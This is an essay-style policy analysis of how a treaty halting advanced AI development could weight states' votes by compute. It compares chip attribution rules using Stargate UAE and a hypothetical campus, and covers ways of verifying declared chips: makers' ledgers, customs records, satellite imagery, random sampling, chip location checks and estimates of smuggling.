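*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on Emirati president Mohamed bin Zayed's website, announced the operators and the choice of Nvidia's GB300 systems. SoftBank of Japan is also a partner. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* says G42 is to fund construction of the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. G42's nationality is therefore easy to settle, but it is hard to distinguish the company from its home government.

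The first 200 megawatts are nearly ready. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna has finished two buildings, begun commissioning them and started preparing for the next phase. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) mentions a separate 100-megawatt AI data centre that Khazna is about to deliver in the emirate of Ajman. G42 expected in October 2025 to complete the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That was before the Iranian attacks that led the government to rethink the wider campus.

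Epoch AI's documentation puts server power at 1,944 watts per GB300, plus about 14 percent for other computing equipment, so the first 200 megawatts would support about 90,000 GB300s, or 230,000 H100e. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold over 2026, to about 52 million H100e, those chips would carry a little under half a percent of the voting weight. If the 200 megawatts also has to cover cooling, it would support only 140,000 to 210,000 H100e, and the share would be smaller. The chips would have no weight under a census of running chips until they are running.

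All of this compute counts for the UAE under the location rule and for the United States under the design rule. The use rule would probably favour the United States too, because OpenAI, as the customer, decides what the chips do, even when the people asking the questions live in the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models.

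The nationality rule is harder to apply because it depends on who owns the chips, which is much less clear than who runs them. If Oracle buys them and rents them to OpenAI, they count for the United States. Epoch AI treats the compute that Oracle supplies to OpenAI under the Stargate name this way. If G42 buys them and brings in the American companies to run them, they count for the UAE, unless the treaty attributes chips to the manager's state instead of the owner's. American export policy allows either arrangement. The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill about two fifths of the first 200 megawatts, and since July 2026 G42 has not needed a licence for more.

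### An invented campus

A hypothetical campus with divided ownership shows the effect of each rule more clearly. The campus is in the UAE and has 100,000 H100e of chips, all designed by an American firm. An American company owns 60 percent of the chips, and an Emirati company owns 40 percent. An American developer rents 80,000 H100e, and Emirati government agencies use the remaining 20,000.

| Rule | UAE | United States | Total counted |
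|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Nationality | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Origin, by design | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Use | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Equal blend of location and nationality | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Full credit for hosting or owning | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Credit only for hosting and owning | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

For the purposes of a halt, this is a large site. Epoch AI says that a developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once, so this site, with a tenth of that, could do at least two. Depending on the rule, it adds anywhere from 0 to 100,000 H100e to the UAE's weight, even though the chips stay in the same place. The range is the same for the United States, but it has many millions of H100e elsewhere, so the choice of rule for this site would barely change its total.

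The blend in the fifth row is a weighted average:

*v(s)* = λ × *L(s)* + (1 − λ) × *N(s)*

*L(s)* is the compute on the territory of state *s*, *N(s)* is the compute its companies own, and λ is the weight the treaty gives to location, between 0 and 1. For the UAE, *v* is 40,000 + 60,000λ, which is 70,000 when λ is one half. λ affects only how much the 60,000 foreign-owned chips add, because the other 40,000 are both located in the UAE and owned by Emirati companies.

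A blend always adds up to the number of chips in the world, and negotiators can agree on a value for λ without agreeing on a principle. Its weakness is that half a vote doesn't match the power either state has. The American company can train at the campus only if both governments let it, so either government can block the training entirely. λ would be set by bargaining, like the tonnage ratios in the Washington Naval Treaty, and each side would probably ask to renegotiate it once its holdings changed.

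### Counting chips twice, or not at all

Giving full credit to every state with either link avoids the bargain, but it counts 100,000 chips as 160,000 units. Dividing each state's total by the enlarged world total makes the shares add up to 100 percent again, but each foreign-owned chip still carries twice the weight of a domestically owned one.

The effect on a vote can be decisive. The invented states X, Y and Z, whose 100 million H100e include 40 million owned by companies from another of the three, would have these shares:

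| | Location | Nationality | Equal blend | Hosting or owning | Hosting and owning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 85% | 67.5% | 61% | 83% |
| Y | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 25% | 17% |
| Z | 20% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 0% |

Under the equal blend, X clears a two-thirds threshold by less than one percentage point and can lift the halt alone, but it falls short if every link earns full credit. So double counting helps the hosts here. Double counting also invites a simple fraud. Suppose Canada and Japan each host 1 million H100e that belong to their own companies. If the companies swap ownership of the machines without moving them, each country still hosts 1 million and now owns another 1 million abroad, so its count doubles although neither country has gained any computing power.

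Under a rule that requires both links, the same exchange would reduce both countries to zero. In the invented campus, the rule leaves the American company's 60,000 H100e with no vote anywhere. It penalises the cross-border investment the UAE is trying to attract, and a host could recover the lost votes by forcing the foreign owner to sell to a local company. The double-credit rule would reward the host for keeping foreign owners, while the location rule would give the host the same votes whoever owned the chips. I find it hard to see a reason to require both links when allocating votes, as opposed to studying which countries are self-sufficient.

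### National and territorial ceilings for tanks

Two separate counts, like those that banking statisticians keep, avoid these problems. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a precedent from arms control. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, with equal totals for NATO and the Warsaw Pact. By 1999 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and three of its former members had joined NATO, so the thirty parties signed an adapted version in Istanbul that set limits for individual states instead.

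The adapted treaty's national ceilings limited the equipment that each state's own forces held anywhere in the treaty area. Its territorial ceilings limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on each state's territory, whichever country they belonged to. An American tank stationed in Germany would have counted towards both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. The United States had no territorial ceiling because none of its territory lies between the Atlantic and the Urals. Foreign forces needed the host's consent to be there, and a host could temporarily exceed its territorial ceiling, normally by up to 153 tanks, to receive reinforcements.

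Counting the same tank twice did no harm, because each ceiling was a separate test and the totals did not have to match the number of tanks in Europe. Requiring one majority by location and another by nationality would work the same way. The 60,000 American-owned H100e in the invented campus would count for the UAE in the location vote and for the United States in the nationality vote. Canada and Japan would gain nothing in either vote by exchanging ownership.

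The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. The tanks belonged to governments, so nobody had to decide the nationality of a company. A state comfortably below both of its ceilings also had little reason to dispute the count, whereas every state would have a reason to dispute every site if the count determined votes.

The adapted treaty never entered into force. All thirty parties had to ratify it, and only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised to do in Istanbul. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The adapted treaty failed because of a dispute over one state's hardware on another state's land, not because of the double ceilings, which were never tested in practice.

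For compute, two majorities would also restrain the United States less than one might expect. With about 72 percent by location and at least 74 percent by nationality, it would pass both tests alone at a threshold of two thirds. Raising the threshold to three quarters would leave it about three points short by location, so it would need the consent of at least one other host. But if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the United States keeps taking 78 percent of the new chips, its share by location a year after the mid-2026 count will be:

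(72 + 1.6 × 78) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 76%

A rolling census would then let the United States pass that test alone as well. Hosts that wanted a lasting say would do better with a minimum number of consenting states, like the one the International Energy Agency requires for ending its emergency measures, because the United States could not meet that requirement by building more data centres.

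## Checking what states declare

A weighted vote requires a chip count, unlike a rule that requires a minimum number of consenting states. Most of the figures would have to come from the states themselves, and each state would have a reason to claim chips it does not have. Proposals for monitoring compute mostly deal with states that hide chips, because a state under a compute cap has a reason to hide them.

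### One declaration for two purposes

A treaty could use the same declaration both to enforce a cap on a state's compute and to set its voting weight. Let *v* be what a state gains in voting weight by declaring one more H100e, and *c* what it loses through the cap, dues and monitoring. The state is tempted to declare too much if *v* is larger than *c*, and too little if *c* is larger. These temptations cancel only if *v* equals *c*, which will seldom happen.

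Under a cap of 5 million H100e, a state with 3 million can declare another million that don't exist without exceeding the cap, so the cap does not deter it from overstating. A state with 6 million must scrap a million or hide them, and may prefer to hide them and give up the votes. The incentive to overstate for votes and the incentive to understate to meet the cap offset each other mainly for states close to 5 million. The value of extra votes also varies. A state one percentage point short of being able to lift the halt alone has a strong incentive to declare chips that don't exist, while a state with 2 percent of the votes gains little by reaching 2.1 percent.

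A state can also overstate and understate its chips at the same time. If it declares 100,000 scrapped chips as working and hides 100,000 working ones of the same model, its declared total is correct, so it keeps its votes and has a secret cluster.

The two purposes are easier to combine if the rules apply to individual chips. The treaty could count a chip toward a state's votes only if it is at a monitored site, and prohibit any large group of chips elsewhere. States would then lose votes by hiding chips, and inspectors could ask to see any chip a state had claimed. A government determined to train AI in secret would still accept that loss.

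Exaggeration is much easier to catch than concealment. Inspectors can ask a state to produce the chips it claims, but they would have to search the whole country to establish that it has no others.

### What a declaration has to contain

| Item | Rules that need it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and model | All | Maker's records and the chip itself |
| Operating status | All, if only running chips count | Power use and a test on site |
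| Site | Location | A visit |
| Legal owner | Nationality | Purchase, lease and loan contracts |
| Ultimate parent | Nationality | Company registers and shareholder records |
| Tenant | Use | Cloud contracts and customer records |

A count by designer needs only the first row. An ageing rule would add the date of installation.

The ultimate parent and the tenant are the hardest items to check, because an inspector can't identify either by examining the chip. An inspector in Brazil can read a GPU's serial number and watch it run, but needs documents to learn that a Brazilian subsidiary owns it and that an American company owns the subsidiary. Those documents may be false. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would end up using the equipment, in deals worth about $390 million.

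Inspectors can miss who is renting chips even when the rest of a state's declaration is accurate. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. Inspectors could have found every chip in its declared place without learning that the work was for a Chinese company.

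### Makers' sales ledgers

The first check on a declaration is whether the chips were made. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for nearly all AI chips, so their production records would cover most of the world's stock. If each declared chip needs a serial number from those records, a state cannot make up 100,000 Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help, and two states cannot both claim the same chip unnoticed.

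Public estimates are a poor substitute for these records. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by dividing up the company's revenue, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024. Meta had said that January that it planned to buy 340,000, but it never confirmed whether it did. Negotiators would struggle to base votes on figures that differ this much.

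Even a perfect ledger shows only the first sale, which for Nvidia is often to a server manufacturer or distributor, and the chip may have burnt out or changed hands since. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry with a unique ID for every state-of-the-art chip, followed by a chain of custody and random audits. Each holder in the chain records the next one, so the last recorded holder has to account for a missing chip.

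The makers' home governments also have an interest in the result. Huawei could add fictitious chips to its ledger to raise China's vote, and Google could do the same for the United States. Inspectors would have to compare each ledger with the number of processor dies the factories produced and the amount of high-bandwidth memory the maker bought. This is feasible because few companies supply either.

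### Customs records

Customs records show when chips cross a border, sometimes soon after they do. In mid-May 2025, TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported, using Taiwanese trade data, that Malaysia had imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in four months, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The data could not show whether the GPUs stayed in Malaysia.

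Shippers also choose how to describe their goods on the form. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officers found 72 AI servers in a consignment declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October Malaysia stopped servers declared as electric components. A truthful description can also be vague, because the main international customs heading for computers covers both laptops and AI servers.

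Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can expose false entries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Part of such a gap can have an innocent explanation, because importers usually record where goods were made and exporters record where they are sending them. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify particular servers or their present owners.

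Malaysia has since made its own records more useful. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that exporters of high-performance American AI chips must get a permit and notify the government at least 30 days in advance. That notice would give a treaty registry time to update a chip's recorded site before the chip moved. But customs officers do not see chips that move between two companies in the same country.

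### Satellite images and power use

Outsiders can check large sites without permission. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permit data to estimate the power and compute of individual sites. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. A count by location would have to rely on declarations and visits for the rest.

China is harder to cover. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treats data on Chinese systems as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Researchers can still estimate the capacity of large Chinese sites. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's Tennessee site, which is the largest in the world.

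Converting power into compute requires knowing which chips a site uses. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 640 H100e of Trainium2 per megawatt. With Nvidia's GB300s, a megawatt that also powers cooling would support between 700 and 1,050 H100e. An analyst who knew only the power capacity could be wrong by more than half. Even so, power capacity limits how much compute a site can hold. A state that declares 500,000 H100e at a 100-megawatt site is exaggerating, whatever chips it has.

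Heat and electricity use also show whether a site is running, but not what it runs, since ordinary servers and cryptocurrency machines get hot too. Small sites escape notice altogether. Sixteen H100s, with cooling and other equipment, draw about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

### Visits and random samples

Inspectors cannot look at millions of chips, but they can draw entries at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *p* of the declared chips does not exist, *n* independent checks find at least one missing chip with probability:

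1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fictitious chip, the number of random checks, *n*, must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fictitious share of the declared chips. If 5 percent are fictitious, 59 checks are enough. If 1 percent are, 299 checks are needed, and if 0.1 percent are, 2,995 are needed. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the holding, so 59 checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000.

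How small a fraud inspectors need to catch depends on how close the state is to a voting threshold. Suppose lifting the halt takes two thirds of the votes and every other state is honest:

| True share of world compute | Fictitious part of its declaration that gives it two thirds | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7.1% | 41 |
| 66% | 2.9% | 101 |
| 66.5% | 0.75% | 400 |

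Even 400 checks cost little compared with the chips. The inspectorate should therefore base each state's sample size on what a false declaration could change, rather than run the same number of checks in every state.

A missing chip does not prove fraud. At the highest failure rate that Meta's record supports, 9 percent a year, an honest register updated once a year would contain about 4 or 5 percent failed chips by the middle of the year. A sample of 59 would nearly always include at least one. Monthly reports of failures would keep that share below 1 percent. Inspectors need larger samples if they want to correct a state's votes and not just detect a shortfall. Estimating a 5 percent shortfall to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 checks.

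The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently, and chips sit together in data centres. Suppose a state declares 100 sites of equal size and five of them are entirely fictitious. Fifty-nine chips drawn from the whole register would be spread over about 45 sites, which means a lot of travel. If inspectors instead visit six random sites and check ten chips at each, they make 60 checks, but their chance of picking a fictitious site is only 27 percent. Once they have found one real chip at a site, the other nine tell them nothing new. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

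*n*(effective) = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of checks per site, and ρ measures how similar chips at the same site are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 when each site's chips are all real or all fake. In the example ρ is 1, so 60 checks give only as much information as six independent ones. To reach 95 percent, inspectors would have to visit 45 of the 100 sites.

Satellites help most in catching states that declare fictitious sites, because those sites have no building or power line. A careful cheat would instead exaggerate the number of chips in real buildings. If the false entries were spread over many sites, inspectors would be more likely to find some on any one visit.

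The timing of inspections matters as much as the sample size. An owner with a week's notice can truck chips from one site to another and have them counted twice. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting several sites on the same day and recording serial numbers. It is harder to stop owners from moving chips after an inspection. Epoch AI lists 2,400 chips from one $120 million order among those allegedly diverted to China, even though Nvidia staff were due to inspect the order because of its size, according to a press report Epoch cites.

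### Chips that report their location

Chips could also provide evidence of their own location. In the usual design, the maker gives each chip a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the server.

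The test can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because network delays can also slow a reply. The test is also hard to use near borders. Many of Malaysia's data centres are in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. To rule out a building 30 kilometres away, the reply would have to arrive within 0.2 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time to compute the signature. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could also answer from another machine.

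The American Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the best-known attempt to make location checks compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the bill would accept inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

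Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026, when negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the act, but it does not name the bills.

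In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described layperson, Rehman (2026) quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". It permits "periodic on-site audits" as one such mechanism, but Rehman rightly objects that periodic visits need not be random or sudden.

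A larger gap for voting is that the bill covers only chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. It would not verify chips that stay in the United States, where about 72 percent of the world's compute is located, and no rival would accept American votes based on unverified chips. The bill is also meant to detect whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden, but a count by location has to establish which country each chip is in.

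Nvidia already has a product that could do some of this checking. In December 2025 it announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service for monitoring GPU health, according to its own post. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the software can use a GPU's signed reports and network delays to estimate which country it is in, starting with the Blackwell generation. The software became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

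Optional software is a weak defence against smugglers, who will not install it. Scher and colleagues note a similar weakness in remote checks generally, since owners could decline to update a chip's firmware. Voting weight reverses the incentive, because if chips earn votes only while they respond to checks, owners' governments will want the software running. A state would lose the votes for any chip that did not respond, and inspectors would not have to work out why. The scheme would also need equivalent software for Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips, and a server that both China and the United States trusted, which would rule out one run by Nvidia.

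### Smuggled chips

The estimates of smuggling into China show how little outsiders can establish without these checks. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e combines two methods. Tracing how chips left legitimate supply chains gave a median of about 530,000, and estimating the size of the Chinese resale market gave about 700,000. The similar medians offer limited reassurance because both ranges are very wide. The combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a gap equal to 6.5 percent of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 and far larger than many countries' entire holdings.

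A register would have caught some of this early. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that the front company could not store or use all the servers it bought. Comparing its purchases with the power supply at the declared site would have given reason to question them after the first few shipments.

Whether smuggled chips should earn votes depends partly on the attribution rule. A location rule would count them for China, like any other chips there. A nationality rule would count them for the owner's state, and a Chinese buyer may legally own them in China, since Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. An origin rule would count most of them for the United States.

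Smuggled chips can train models as well as any others, so the parties to the treaty need to know where they are. Nobody would declare them if doing so earned no votes and exposed the buyers to prosecution, but the United States would object that granting votes for them rewards a breach of its law. A workable compromise is an amnesty with a deadline. Smuggled chips that a state declares by the first census would count toward its votes, and their buyers would be safe from prosecution for the purchase. Chips that surfaced later without a chain of custody would be monitored but earn no votes. On the median estimate, the amnesty would add about 3 percent of the world's compute to China's count. The parties would have to announce it and close it quickly, or smugglers would rush to use it.

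### Registration under the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers much of what a voting register would need, although its purpose is to prevent secret training. It would not rely on voluntary declarations, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Under the proposed agreement, police and intelligence agencies in member countries would locate existing chips using mandatory reports, supply chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one state can demand at another's site. The parties would track new chips from production onwards. Concentrations of more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would be illegal outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in these facilities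 until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. States outside the agreement could not own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

The 16-chip limit makes sense for preventing secret training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach the agreement's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Such small groups hardly matter for a vote, and a register could leave them out.

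Scher and colleagues also reject monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on the absolute number left unmonitored. Votes depend on each state's share of compute, so a voting register could start with new production if necessary. At the recent rate of growth, the register would cover most of the world's compute within a year. If production stopped, it would never reach that coverage, and the parties would have to find the old chips before the first vote.

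### Commercial secrets and refused inspectors

A full register would reveal where companies keep their chips, who rents them and how fast the companies are growing. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. But the inspectorate needs only serial numbers and models to find chips that two states have claimed. Each state could keep the site, owner and tenant of every chip to itself and give the inspectorate a hash of each entry, a short code computed from the entry and a secret random number. Nobody can work back from the code to the entry. Inspectors would pick codes at random, and the state would have to reveal those entries and produce the chips. Because any change to an entry would change its code, the state could not rewrite the register after seeing the picks.

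Operating status can stay fairly private as well. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips and treat a late answer as a sign that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Ownership is harder to hide from inspectors because somebody has to read the contracts, but the parties could leave that to accountants bound to secrecy.

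Some governments will refuse inspectors anyway, most likely at military sites. Under a cap on compute, a refusal leaves other states unsure what the building contains. If compute instead determines voting weight, the treaty can simply give no votes for chips that nobody may inspect. But removing those chips from the count raises every other state's share, so a state close to the threshold could demand access to a rival's most secret site in the hope of a refusal. The treaty can prevent this by keeping uninspected chips in the world total while letting nobody vote with them.

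Under a nationality rule, a state could lose votes because another state refuses inspections. Brazil, for example, could shut out inspectors and so cancel the votes the United States gets for American-owned chips there. In that case the last verified count should stand until inspectors get in, perhaps reduced for chips expected to have failed since.

### Double claims and who decides them

Two states may claim the same chip in good faith. A joint venture's contracts may be ambiguous about who controls it, or a company may move its headquarters midway through the year. Comparing serial numbers across declarations would reveal the conflict at once. Resolving it is much easier under a location rule, because an inspector can check where the chip is, than under a nationality rule, which requires someone to interpret company documents. The International Court of Justice avoided that kind of inquiry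 in 1960 by preferring registered tonnage.

When two states claim the same chips, it is safer to count them for the last undisputed holder until the dispute is settled, with the burden of proof on the new claimant. If the chips counted for neither state, any government could suspend a rival's votes by filing a claim. For chips that have never been registered, the host state could hold the votes provisionally, since its claim is the easiest to verify.

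The parties should not settle these disputes by a compute-weighted vote, because the largest holders would be judging their own holdings. The draft by Scher and colleagues commits the parties to a dispute resolution process, but it also gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical staff's decisions, so a dispute between those two could last indefinitely. It would be better for the inspectorate to decide questions of fact, such as whether a chip exists and where it is. A panel of arbitrators from states with no stake in the outcome could decide questions of ownership.

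The panel would need a short deadline. The ruling in the IMCO dispute took almost 17 months. At the recent rate of growth, the world's stock of compute would nearly quadruple in that time, so the disputed chips would lose most of their voting weight before the ruling.

Most disputes need not delay a vote. The inspectorate can count the votes twice, once with every disputed chip counted for lifting the halt and once with them all counted against. If both counts give the same result, the dispute can wait. If they differ, the halt should stay in place until the panel rules, because the parties can vote again later but cannot undo a training run.
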